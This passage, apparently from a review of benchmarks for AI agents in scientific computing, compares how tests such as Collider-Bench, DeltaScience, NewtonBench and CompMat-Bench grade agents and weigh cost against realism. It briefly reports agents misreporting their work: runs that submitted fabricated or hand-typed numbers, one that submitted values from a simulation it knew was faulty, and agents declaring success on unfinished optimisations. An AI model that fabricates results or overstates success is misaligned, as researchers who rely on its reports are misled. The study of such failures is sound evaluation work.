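Other groups have made different choices about what to execute. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair scientific code. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives them a large set of ready-made functions to call, and *ScienceBoard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has them operate desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents reproduce published particle-physics analyses. *DeltaScience* (DeltaScience Team, 2026) sets private problems from laboratories and companies.

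| Benchmark | What runs | What the agent submits | How the grader decides | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Science | Code from 98 scientific repositories | A repair to the code | Hidden tests, all of which must pass | 47.9% of 119 tasks (Claude Opus 5) |
| SciAgentGym | 1,780 prepared functions | Answers to a series of sub-questions | Every sub-answer must be correct | 41.3% of 259 tasks (GPT-5) |
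| ScienceBoard | Desktop programs such as ChimeraX and Celestia | A change in the program's state, or an answer | A script reads the program's internal state | About 20% of 169 tasks |
| Collider-Bench | Three particle-physics simulators in sequence | Predicted numbers of collision events | Distance from a reference, plus a check for fabrication | No agent reliably matched an expert-supervised run (10 tasks) |
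| DeltaScience | Specialist software chosen for each task | Designs, data, code or reports | A separate program gives a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail | 61.3 out of 100 on 65 tasks (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The scores are not comparable with one another, since the tasks, the scoring rules and the generations of models all differ.

### How much of the tool the agent handles

SciAgentGym comes closest to a mocked tool, although its functions do real calculations. Shen and colleagues wrapped established packages, such as RDKit and the atomic simulation library ASE, in functions with fixed input and output types. An agent that leaves out a required input gets an error message and can try again. The team took problems from existing question sets, discarded those that four leading models answered correctly more than half the time on average, and kept the remaining problems for which a complete sequence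 of function calls led to the answer.

This design is good for studying how agents combine tools. GPT-5's success rate fell from 60.6% to 30.9% as the number of steps increased. But the authors of a function have already decided much of what a scientist would normally have to decide. An agent that calls a function for a molecule's three-dimensional properties need not know how to install RDKit or write a script for it. (Agents can also run their own Python code, so the restriction is not complete.)

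Real calculations do not guarantee a sensible question, either. In one SciAgentGym example, at least as the paper summarises it, the agent has to find the best "rod-shaped" molecule out of four by minimising a score that rises with asphericity. Asphericity is zero for a sphere and highest for a rod, so minimising the score favours the least rod-like candidate. The agent calls the tools, recovers from an error and reaches the expected answer. It therefore passes a test of tool use, even though it has picked the wrong molecule for a chemist who wanted a rod-shaped one.

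ScienceBoard has agents work in the original scientific programs through their usual interfaces. One task is to set the date in Celestia, a planetarium program, to Julian day 2,400,000, and another is to display a particular map layer. To grade the tasks, Sun and colleagues added a small server to each program, in some cases editing and recompiling the source code, so that a script can read the date, the list of layers or the atoms on display. Comparing screenshots would work poorly because correct results can look different, as when a protein is displayed from another angle.

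A pass shows that the agent can carry out an operation somebody else has chosen, but it is little evidence that the agent would know which operation a research question requires. The low scores are also probably out of date, because Sun and colleagues tested earlier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI now reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use.

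In SWE-bench Science, the agent repairs the tool itself. It gets a repository as it stood before a repair, a description of the problem and some public tests. One task concerns dpdata, which converts simulation data between formats. Some files record the stress on a simulated material, but dpdata needs the virial, which differs from stress by a factor of the volume and, in some conventions, a sign. Code that copies the stress unconverted runs without errors, but anyone who later trains a force field on the data gets bad forces without knowing why.

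After the agent submits its repair, hidden tests check other cases, such as different sizes, orderings or boundary conditions. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the hidden tests, but fully solved only 47.9% of the tasks, which requires passing every hidden test. Comparing the first and last figures slightly exaggerates the problem, since about 21 points of the gap come from harder tests and the remaining 27 from the all-or-nothing rule. The rule is reasonable for scientific software, where a program that is right for most inputs can still give a researcher wrong results, but a user who only needs the common cases may care more about the hidden-test average.

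Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when given scientific background, such as equations, excerpts from papers or an expert's diagnosis. On 91 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with this material and 33 without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the background and twelve only without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if the background had no effect. Still, the result suggests that missing facts are not the main obstacle for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model.

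A good score on these repair tasks is evidence that an agent can maintain the code behind a simulation. The tasks don't test whether it can use that code for research, because it never has to decide which simulation would answer a scientific question.

### Rebuilding a published analysis

Collider-Bench tests much more of the research process. Each task starts from a published search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists collide protons and record what comes out. The agent must use public software to reproduce the paper's prediction of how many collisions, or events, a hypothetical particle would add to the data. MadGraph simulates the initial collision, Pythia turns the outgoing quarks and gluons into sprays of particles, and Delphes approximates how the detector would record them. The agent then writes code that applies the paper's selection rules, such as requiring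 an energetic photon, and counts the events that pass.

To turn simulated events into a prediction for the real experiment, it must also rescale them. Leaving aside how often the particles decay in the required way, the expected number is

N = σ × L × (events selected / events simulated)

where σ, the cross-section, measures how readily collisions produce the particles, and L measures how much collision data the experiment collected. In these searches L is 35.9 inverse femtobarns. If σ is 10 femtobarns and 5% of the simulated events survive, the prediction is 10 × 35.9 × 0.05, or about 18 events. An agent that looks up the cross-section for the wrong particle mass will get every bin of the histogram wrong by the same factor, while the shape of the histogram stays right. Faroughy and colleagues found that this was a common problem, and that agents were much better at the shape than at the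 total.

The main score is the relative distance between the agent's histogram ŷ and the reference y:

d = √[Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ²]

where k runs over the bins. If every bin is 30% too high, d is 0.30. Faroughy and colleagues count a result as a success if d is below 0.33, which was the worst result on any task when a physicist supervised an AI agent using the same software. That is a fairly generous standard. It is also more generous to some errors than to others, because squaring gives the fullest bins most of the weight. Suppose the reference has 100, 20 and 5 events in three bins. An agent that gets the first two right and predicts nothing in the third has d ≈ 0.05 and passes easily. Faroughy and colleagues defend this on the ground that sparse bins depend more on fine details of the modelling. In many searches, however, the sparse bins at high energy are where a new particle would stand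 out most clearly, so a physicist might not want to use that histogram.

An agent could also produce a good histogram without running a simulation, since some of the reference values are in published papers. A language model therefore reads each agent's files and the record of its actions. Across 364 runs, it judged that 87% of the results came from a genuine attempt, 6% had no valid result and 6% were fabricated. Most of the fabrications came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Typical examples were numbers typed in by hand and random samples drawn from a made-up distribution. The check covers only where the numbers came from. In one run that passed it, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and fixed the error. The corrected simulation did not finish within the limit of two and a half hours, so the submitted values came from the faulty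 version.

Collider-Bench tests whether an agent can fill the gaps in a published method, which MDGYM mostly does not test because its instructions are detailed. However, Collider-Bench has only ten tasks, drawn from four searches by the same experiment. Its reference values also depend on the experiment's internal software, which the public tools only approximate. A small error may therefore come from the difference in software, but a large one is good evidence that the agent went wrong.

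### Grading problems without a single answer

DeltaScience shares some authors with DEPLOY-MASTER, at the company DP Technology and the AI for Science Institute in Beijing, and is the sort of evaluation that the earlier paper proposed. Agents have between one and 48 hours per task. A separate container, which the agent cannot reach, holds the answers and the grading program. In 23 of the 65 tasks, which have no reference answer, the agent must design something, such as a molecule or a quantum circuit, and the grader measures how well the design performs.

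One of the few public tasks concerns a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. From the machine's geometry and currents, the agent must compute the plasma's boundary at 212 moments. The grader measures the largest distance from a hidden reference boundary at each moment and takes the 95th percentile, E. A published solver, FreeGSNKE, has an E of 35.11 millimetres, and matching it earns a score of 0.2. From there the score rises in a straight line to 1 at 30 millimetres:

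S = 0.2 + 0.8 × (35.11 − E) / 5.11

The pass mark is 0.4, or 33.83 millimetres, so an agent has to do slightly better than the published solver. One submission passed with 33.08 millimetres even though its boundary was off by 62.53 millimetres at the worst moment. The test uses the 95th percentile, so roughly ten of the 212 moments can be badly wrong without affecting the result. That may be fine for studying typical behaviour, but less so for knowing when the plasma is about to touch the wall.

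A graded score preserves information that a pass or fail result loses, including how close a failed attempt came. *DeltaScience* also reports how often agents succeed when they repeat a task. Over five runs, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 32 tasks every time, seven sometimes and 26 never. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 33 tasks at least once, compared with 39 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only ten every time. A scientist without an answer key cannot tell which run succeeded, so the two agents differ much more in practice than their best results suggest.

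Among runs that scored zero, 68.4% finished but submitted work that failed the scientific check, while 28.2% ran out of time. This fits the pattern in molecular simulation, where stronger agents had fewer crashes and a larger share of wrong answers. The 68.4% may include designs whose shortcomings the agent had already detected, so it is not a count of silent errors.

In DeltaScience, the harness affected scores more than the model did. The model HY4 scored 11 points higher in one harness than in another, while swapping models within a harness changed the score by five or six points. Kumar and colleagues found that the model mattered far more than the harness in MDGYM. The two results are compatible because DeltaScience compared models of fairly similar ability, while MDGYM's models ranged from very weak to strong.

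DeltaScience keeps its tasks private, so developers cannot easily train on them. Possible training on the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science makes the rise in scores there hard to interpret. But the privacy also means that outsiders can inspect only three of DeltaScience's tasks. On 18 of the 65 tasks, no agent passed in any run. Those tasks may be very hard, but a faulty grader would produce the same result, and only the benchmark's own reviewers can currently check for one.

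## The case for simplified tests

One of the main arguments for simplified tests is that their reference values are easier to trust. Testers who write a small simulator themselves choose the law that generates the data, so they can compare any answer with it. The other main arguments are that a simple test can isolate one skill, that it takes little enough computing to repeat thousands of times, that software updates cannot break it, and that it needs no licence or computing cluster.

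Simplified tests are much cheaper to run. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) had agents look for altered laws of physics. They ran 11 models in two set-ups on 324 tasks, four times each, for a total of 28,512 attempts. The whole study cost about $10,000, or at most 35 cents per attempt. One attempt at a Terminal-Bench-Science task costs about $24 with the leading models, nearly 70 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two studies used models of different dates and prices.

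Containers and automatic installers like DEPLOY-MASTER have weakened the argument about updates, though not the one about licences.

### A simulated reactor

Atomic layer deposition builds a thin film, such as the insulating layers in a computer chip, a tiny amount at a time. Two gases, a precursor and a coreactant, enter the reactor in turn, and a purge after each one clears what is left. Each gas reacts only with sites that the other has prepared on the surface, so the reaction stops by itself when those sites run out. A dose that is too short leaves the layer incomplete, and one that is too long wastes gas and time. Engineers usually find the right dose by plotting growth per cycle against dose time and looking for where the curve flattens.

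Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, replaced the reactor with a formula:

g = g₀ (1 − e^(−k₁t₁))(1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

Here g is the growth per cycle, g₀ its maximum, t₁ and t₂ the two dose times, and k₁ and k₂ the speeds at which the gases react. In one process, g₀ is 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), k₁ is 5 per second and k₂ is 4 per second. Doses of 0.2 seconds then give 0.42 ångströms, while doses of two seconds give almost exactly 1. The agent does not see the formula or its constants. It proposes dose times, gets the resulting growth back, and repeats this until it declares the process optimised.

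Yanguas-Gil tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on five such processes from two starting points, with ten runs for each combination. The 200 runs used about 2,300 simulated growths. At an assumed ten minutes per growth, a real reactor would have had to run continuously for 16 days.

The agents reported success in 199 of the 200 runs. Yanguas-Gil knew g₀ and could therefore check these reports. Most were reasonable, and the median growth was 2% below the maximum. But when both gases reacted slowly and the starting doses were short, GPT-5 stopped at 86% of the maximum on average and still reported success every time. On a real reactor, the tester would have had to measure growth at much longer doses to discover this.

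A harder version added a small amount of growth that never stops, as happens when some coreactant remains in the chamber when the precursor enters. The agent was supposed to notice that the process was not self-limiting. It did so in three of ten runs with 3 ångströms per minute of extra growth, six of ten with 4.8, and five of ten with 6. Overall, it missed the problem in 16 of 30 runs. Ten runs at each rate are too few to show that stronger effects were easier to spot.

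The agent's written reasoning was mostly sound. The difference between the runs was how long a dose the agent had tried. At 3 ångströms per minute, extending the dose from one second to two adds only 0.05 ångströms, which looks like a curve about to flatten. Extending it to 15 seconds adds about 0.7 ångströms, which is hard to miss. The instructions may have contributed by describing long doses as wasteful. With a formula instead of a reactor, one could remove that sentence and repeat the test a few hundred times for little more than the price of the model calls.

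The formula leaves out sticking valves, contamination from earlier growths, and the chemicals a poor choice would use up. The agent chooses only two numbers, and its instructions state that the purge times are already optimised, so it cannot purge too briefly and cause the fault it is supposed to detect. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, argues that a virtual tool need not match any particular reactor, as long as it covers a wide enough range of behaviour. That seems right for testing how an agent searches. It is less convincing for damaged equipment and cross-contamination, which the same review lists among the dangers of connecting agents to real tools, because a simulator only includes the accidents its author thought to add.

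### Invented laws

An agent that reports that gravity weakens with the square of distance may have worked this out from the data or remembered it. Invented worlds are meant to remove this ambiguity. An early example is DiscoveryWorld, which *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes as 120 tasks in a text-based simulator, with separate scores for completing a task and explaining the result.

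Zheng and colleagues built NewtonBench by altering 12 known laws. For example, they might change the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 1.5 and adjust the constant's units to keep the equation consistent. They made 108 altered laws at three levels of difficulty and put each into three experimental set-ups. In the first, the agent sets the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and observes the force directly. In the other two, the law is one of several equations in a larger system. The prompt supplies the other equations, and the agent must work out the altered law from the system's final output.

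GPT-5, the best model in the study, found the correct form of the law in these percentages of attempts:

| Altered law | On its own | In a simple system | In a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.4 | 94.4 | 68.8 |
| Medium | 91.7 | 83.3 | 47.2 |
| Hard | 83.3 | 65.3 | 29.9 |

These results show how isolating one difficulty can help explain why a model fails. GPT-5's score fell only nine points when the law was harder but stood alone, then another 53 when the hard law was part of a complex system. Its main difficulty was therefore getting at the law through the apparatus. GPT-5-mini struggled with the harder laws even on their own, falling from 92.4% to 47.9%. A benchmark with only hard laws in complex systems would have given GPT-5 a score of 30% without showing why it scored so low.

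The same table counts against simplified tests. Success fell most steeply as the set-up became less simple, and even the complex systems consist of a few equations. Testing GPT-5 only on isolated laws would have badly overestimated its performance on set-ups one step closer to a real experiment. Random errors at a level of just 0.0001 also cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15%. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a later study, still left noise out of all 972 NewtonBench trials it ran for each of its Gemini models.

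Even when the true law is known, a grader must judge whether an answer is equivalent to it, because one formula can take many forms. NewtonBench uses a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The judge in the 2026 study is Gemini 4 Argon, which did not exist when NewtonBench came out. Scores may shift a little when the judge changes, even though the simulated laws will give the same numbers in ten years.

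Altering a law seems to remove most of the benefit of memory. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 118 problems from current research and added new terms to a published formula for each. They also tested which original formulas each of 14 models could write down given only a list of the variables. The models recovered the published part of the altered law in 92% of attempts when all of them knew the original formula, and in 61% when none did. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12 to 13% of attempts, whether or not they knew the original. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published part but none found the added terms.

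*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each classic law with an altered version and gives the agent the same interface for both. Given a fixed set of observations, nine models on average found the exact formula in 58.6% of attempts on the classic laws and 0% on the altered versions.

Memory does not explain the whole drop. The observations came from only four experiments, and many formulas can fit four results. Under those conditions, it is sensible for an agent to use its knowledge of a law it recognises, and it may not have enough data to identify an unfamiliar one. Zhao and colleagues also tested laws from papers published after the models' training data ended, so neither the original nor the altered versions could have been memorised. Success was 21.3% on the originals and 8.9% on the altered versions. Altered laws are therefore harder even without memorised answers, perhaps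 because the changes make them more complicated or less like other laws the models have seen.

A more basic objection is that scientists want an agent to use what it knows about chemistry and physics, so failure in an invented world does not show that it would fail in the real one. In the reactor study, hints about the chemistry or the expected dose cut the average number of experiments from 21 to about 14, although the final dose times were no better. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this objection by varying how much background knowledge the agent receives, so a tester can measure how much the agent depends on that knowledge without taking all of it away.

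Agents in invented worlds also avoid many of the errors they could make with real software. In NewtonBench, an experiment is a short list of numbers in a format the prompt explains, so there is no long manual to misread and no two files can disagree about the number of atoms. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent also knows from the start which variables matter. DiscoverPhysics, whose worlds include hidden particles and forces that change over time, doesn't give the agent that help. It acknowledges, however, that its worlds still have few particles, no faulty instruments and only a small amount of well-behaved noise.

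### Tool calls that no tool answers

A tester can mock a tool by saving replies from the real program in advance or by having a language model write a reply to each request. Saved replies are accurate but cover only the requests the tester foresaw. A language model can reply to any request, but it doesn't solve the equations, so a bad set-up may get the same plausible answer as a good one.

In the simplest version, the agent gets no reply to its command, and the tester grades the command itself. Yanguas-Gil's review describes such a test for a real deposition reactor whose interface has a few functions. The agent reads which gas is connected to which channel and writes the command for a requested growth. The tester compares that command with the correct one, so the reactor doesn't need to be on.

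Some requests name the gases, for example ten cycles of trimethylaluminium and water. Others name only the product, such as alumina, and the agent must work out which gases to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, nine models averaged 0.96 on the first kind of request and 0.82 on the second. Both kinds need a command in the same format, so the gap reflects the models' knowledge of chemistry rather than their ability to use the interface. Most models did worse on rarely published processes and on counterintuitive ones, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal. The test is already too easy for some models, such as o3, which scored 1.0 on the first kind of request and 0.96 on the second.

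A test that ends when the agent gives the starting command is a sensible check before anyone connects the agent to expensive equipment, and it costs almost nothing. But the agent never finds out what its command did, so the test cannot show whether it would notice that a film is too thin, recover from a crash or stop a growth that is going wrong. Most of the GROMACS simulations that Codex started in the May version of MDGYM never finished, and such a test could have counted all the unfinished ones as successes.

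### When a narrow test is the better instrument

Narrow tests are most useful for finding out why an agent failed. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a children's game. The agent names things to buy at an alien market and must work out that the aliens sell nothing with a p or an m in its name. GPT-5 did much better than the other models at first, but it also ran far more experiments. The other models improved markedly when they were told to make a set number of attempts, so much of the difference had come from their stopping too soon. This would have been hard to establish in a task where the agent could also fail in many other ways.

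The tester can also calculate how many attempts an agent is likely to need before it meets a refusal. About 32% of common English words contain a p or an m, so an agent that tries ten random words has a 98% chance of at least one refusal. If the forbidden letter were z, which occurs in 1.3% of the words, that chance would fall to 12%, and the agent would need about 230 attempts to raise it to 95%.

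Werbrouck and colleagues then used a simulated reactor with invented chemicals. When the reactions were fast, the agent discovered in all three runs that they were self-limiting. The researchers then slowed one reaction and made its chemical evaporate less readily, so the agent had to heat it and use doses of at least 40 seconds. Every run failed, and doubling the available time did not help. Finally, they told the agent roughly how much a complete layer should weigh. One of three runs then found the slow reaction, one stayed stuck, and one produced a film by a different process and gave it the wrong name. Three runs per condition is very few, but the results suggest that the agent had no way to tell that its growth was abnormally small. An engineer could supply the expected weight on a real reactor too.

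DiscoverPhysics isolates the effect of choosing experiments. In one mode, the agent decides where to place particles and what to measure. In another, the simulator picks the starting conditions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they had chosen, while open-source models did about equally well either way, so they apparently gained little from choosing. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) allows a similar comparison, with one scene that has ordinary physics and 14 others that each change a single law. If an agent succeeds in the ordinary scene but fails in an altered one, the interface is unlikely to be the problem.

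Knowing the true law also lets a tester distinguish good predictions from correct explanations. In DiscoverPhysics, an agent must both predict and explain a world well to pass it. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained the worlds slightly better and passed 26% of them on a single attempt, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5. A real system that nobody fully understands would have no agreed explanation to grade against.

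A narrow test misses a failure when the cause lies in something the tester removed. An agent could pass separate tests on choosing gases and choosing dose times, and still be unable to grow an alumina film because it purges too briefly, which neither test covers. Other failures appear only when steps interact. An agent may handle each step well in isolation but fail to notice, late in a long run, that an early choice was wrong. A tester who suspects a particular step can isolate it, but usually has to watch the agent attempt the whole job to know which step to suspect.

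A narrow score can also be better at predicting how models compare than at predicting which problems a given model will do well on. Huang and colleagues used their 118 problems in two settings. In one, the model fits a formula to real scientific data, and in the other it queries a simulator that follows an invented law. Across the 14 models, average scores in the two settings were strongly correlated (r = 0.83), even without the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini. But across problems, GPT-6's score on the invented version barely predicted how well it would fit the real data (r = 0.06). Part of the reason may be that the two settings measure different things, since, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they differ in how the agent collects its data and how it is scored.

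Testers can sometimes isolate one part of the work without building an artificial world. Kumar and colleagues isolated analysis by giving models the correct output of real simulations. Huang and colleagues used real data and scored every formula that agents tried, as well as the one they submitted. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 0.14 higher than the one it submitted, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a gap of 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The weaker model often found good formulas and then submitted worse ones. An artificial world is harder to replace when the tester wants to change a cause, for example by slowing one reaction while leaving the rest of the chemistry alone.

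## The case for computing the expensive parts in advance

Kumar and colleagues used precomputed outputs in one experiment, to test analysis on its own. Other benchmarks rely on precomputation throughout, mainly to save money. Their agents either prepare inputs for a simulation that nobody will run or analyse outputs from one that somebody else has run. The argument for this middle position is that scientists do most of their thinking before and after a simulation, while the time in between is mainly spent on computation.

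### Three ways to handle cost

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) compares precomputation with two other ways to handle heavy computation, exclusion and rerunning. Exclusion leaves computationally heavy work out of the test. CORE-Bench, for example, uses only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which has agents replicate astrophysics papers, limits each paper's core results to six hours of computing and provides intermediate data for more demanding steps. Such tests are practical to run, but an agent that does well on them may never have set up a calculation that takes a day.

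If a benchmark requires agents to rerun calculations, every attempt uses more computing time. AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten materials papers, works this way (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*). Each attempt may use 96 processor cores for 72 hours, or 6,912 core-hours. An agent that used its full allowance on every claim would need nearly 590,000 core-hours, though most attempts presumably use far less than the allowance.

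How much precomputation helps depends on the software. *KISS* (2026) reran a real hydrology model in 3,000 trials, 100 for each combination of ten agents and three river basins, so precomputation would have gained little. At the other extreme, *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) built eight tasks on gravitational-wave simulations and catalogues that represent more than 500 million core-hours, which a single 96-core machine would take almost 600 years to repeat. In one task, the agent receives waveforms from simulated pairs of merging black holes and builds a fast approximation to them; the best attempt had a mismatch about 30 times the target. Nobody could set this task if every agent had to produce the waveforms first.

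Laboratory results can also be collected in advance. In five of the six campaigns in *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), the agent chooses experiments from a fixed pool and receives the recorded results. One campaign, on a reaction chemists use to join carbon atoms, has a pool of 2,764 experiments, of which 168 meet the criteria for success. The agent can request 192 of them, so choosing at random would find about 12 successes on average. A fixed pool lets the tester calculate this baseline without running more experiments, but it also prevents the agent from trying anything the original chemists didn't.

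### How CompMat-Bench works

CompMat-Bench is the fullest attempt to build a benchmark on precomputation. Zhang and colleagues screened 1,912 articles from four journals and chose 14 studies, plus a fifteenth as a pilot. They rejected studies that were public before August 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. A language model then broke each study into steps, and the researchers picked connected groups of steps they could afford to reproduce. Precomputation therefore still excludes work that is too expensive to run even once.

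Of the 65 steps chosen, 30 needed a computing cluster. Nearly every one of these became two tasks, one on preparing the inputs and one on analysing the saved outputs. The other 35 steps run within minutes, so the agent carries them out itself. The resulting 94 tasks involve 12 scientific codes, of which VASP is the most common, with 28 tasks. In these tasks, agents write VASP's input files or read its output but never run the program, which avoids the licence problem that makes VASP awkward to use in a public test.

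A study of chromium nitride illustrates the method. The spins of the chromium atoms, which make each atom a tiny magnet, form a regular pattern, with half pointing one way and half the other. A disturbance of this pattern travels through the crystal as a wave, and a magnon is the smallest unit of that wave. To compute magnon energies, the agent first prepares DFT inputs. It then works out the exchange constants, which measure how strongly pairs of spins influence each other, and uses them in a simpler model of the spins. For the shortest waves, at the zone boundary, two kinds of magnon differ in energy by 6.1272 millielectronvolts.

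Each stage is a separate task that starts from correct earlier results. An agent that gets the DFT inputs wrong still receives correct exchange constants for the last task, so a wrong splitting must come from the spin-wave calculation. The tolerance is 10%, so any value between about 5.51 and 6.74 passes. The reference value comes from the testers' own reproduction of the study. Their results sometimes differ from the published ones, mostly because papers omit some inputs.

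Grading an input file without running it is harder than grading a number, because a scientist can set up the same calculation in many valid ways. Zhang and colleagues graded the files with fixed rules instead of a language model. The 94 tasks have 1,191 checks, with a median of 12 per task, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check.

| Kind of check | Number | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
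| Range | 696 | A number within a tolerance, or above or below a limit |
| Physical equivalence | 192 | Different descriptions of the same thing, such as a crystal shifted sideways as a whole |
| Subset | 184 | Any file with the decisive settings right, such as magnetic settings for a magnetic material |
| Exact match | 105 | Only the reference answer, such as an integer, a sign or a label |

(The remaining 14 checks cover matters such as syntax and ordering.)

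A typical range check sets a minimum for the plane-wave cutoff, which determines how many simple waves a DFT program uses to build up the electrons' wavefunctions. The check needs only a minimum because results converge as the cutoff rises. An agent could therefore pass while requesting far more computation than it needs, even though research budgets limit computation. *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark of 12 physics simulators, instead scores agents partly on how much computation their chosen settings require.

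Fixed rules can also reject a correct answer that their authors did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues corrected several such cases and accept that others may remain.

### Single tasks and whole workflows

CompMat-Bench also varies how much help the agent gets. Reduced-guidance prompts leave out the full prompt's advice on method but keep the goal, the inputs and the grading rules. For example, the reduced magnon prompt does not name the two mathematical steps that turn a model of interacting spins into separate waves. Only 52 tasks have a reduced version, because the full prompts for the other 42 contained no advice on method.

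The researchers also joined tasks from the same study into eight workflows of three or four stages. In a workflow, the agent gets no saved outputs and must run every calculation itself within five hours on a 128-core machine. Because the workflows are based on the same research as the single tasks, comparing the two can show whether results on the single tasks, which require less computation, predict results on the workflows.

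Seven models attempted all four combinations of task length and guidance. Each ran every workflow three times, for 24 runs per level of guidance.

| Model | Single tasks, full guidance | Single tasks, reduced guidance | Workflows, full guidance | Workflows, reduced guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.7% | 94.2% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
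| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.1% | 59.6% | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 66.0% | 59.6% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.0% | 53.8% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Two more models attempted only the single tasks with full guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score overall, 97.9%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, 62.8%, but only because it failed to finish 34 tasks within the one-hour limit. When it had two and a half hours for those tasks, its score rose to 91.5%, so its low score reflects slowness more than a lack of ability.

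The strongest models did noticeably worse only when the task was longer and the guidance was also reduced. Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 guided workflow runs but failed three of the 24 with reduced guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on workflows with reduced guidance was 75%, compared with about 90% in the other three conditions. This condition is the closest to research because the agent has to plan the calculation as well as carry it out. However, the samples are small, and the three runs of each workflow don't count as independent problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appears to do better with less guidance, but the difference is only two runs.

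### Does the cheap test predict the expensive one?

The best evidence for precomputation is that the seven models ranked in nearly the same order on the single tasks as on the workflows. The rank correlation was 0.93 with full guidance and 0.92 with reduced guidance, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For a typical model, the 94 single tasks took about 75 core-hours and the 24 workflow runs about 3,300, so the single tasks needed roughly 2% as much computing.

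This result is useful for choosing between models, but 0.93 is weaker than it sounds because the seven models fall into two groups. Four passed between 84 and 91 of the 94 tasks, and three passed between 62 and 64. A test that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.75. The single tasks did better than that mainly because they ranked the top four almost exactly right. They were little help in ranking the bottom three, where Qwen3.8-Max came slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 on the single tasks but behind it on the workflows.

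Agreement in ranking also doesn't show how well any of the models would do on workflows. If every model had completed half as many workflows, the correlation would be the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were one task apart on the single tasks, at about 90%, but with reduced guidance they completed 75% and 54% of the workflow runs. A researcher who expected 90% on the workflows would have greatly overestimated Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers also can't correct single-task scores by a standard amount, because Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better on guided workflows than on single tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did 24 points worse.

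All seven models completed more of the guided workflow runs than their single-task pass rates would imply if failures were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 90.4% of single tasks, so it should get through three in a row about 0.904³ ≈ 74% of the time, but it completed 92% of the workflow runs. GLM-5.3 completed 67%, more than double its estimate of 29%. Agents in a workflow can correct a mistake when the software reports it, which probably explains part of the difference. Grading may explain some of the rest, because a workflow passes if its final quantities are right, while an input task fails if one setting is missing, even if that setting would barely have changed the result. The eight workflows may also come from easier studies.

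Another limit of the correlation, more serious for the general case, is that the evidence comes entirely from workflows that had to fit into five hours on one machine. Testers could rerun these calculations, but precomputation matters most for calculations that are impractical to rerun. Checking whether success on gwBenchmarks predicts success at simulating merging black holes would require letting agents run those simulations.

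The 2% figure also depends on which core-hours are counted and how often each workflow is run. The core-hours behind it work out at 12 minutes per single task on four cores and a little over an hour per workflow run on 128, so they seem to include time when cores sat idle while the model generated its output. Running each workflow once instead of three times would take about 1,100 core-hours and raise the share to 7%, but a ranking based on eight runs would be much noisier. The 75 core-hours also exclude the computing time used to produce the saved outputs, which matters less as more agents use them. *Looking Under the Streetlight* (2026), on the evaluation of generative models for molecular dynamics, argues that whoever publishes a computed reference value should also publish the total computing time, the uncertainty and the procedure behind it. A tester could then work out how many agents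 must take a test before precomputation saves more computing time than it used.

### Errors that a run would have exposed

The models that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely had the most trouble preparing inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the input tasks and 97% of the others, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 37% and about 80%. Some of the gap between input tasks and the others comes from the design of the test.

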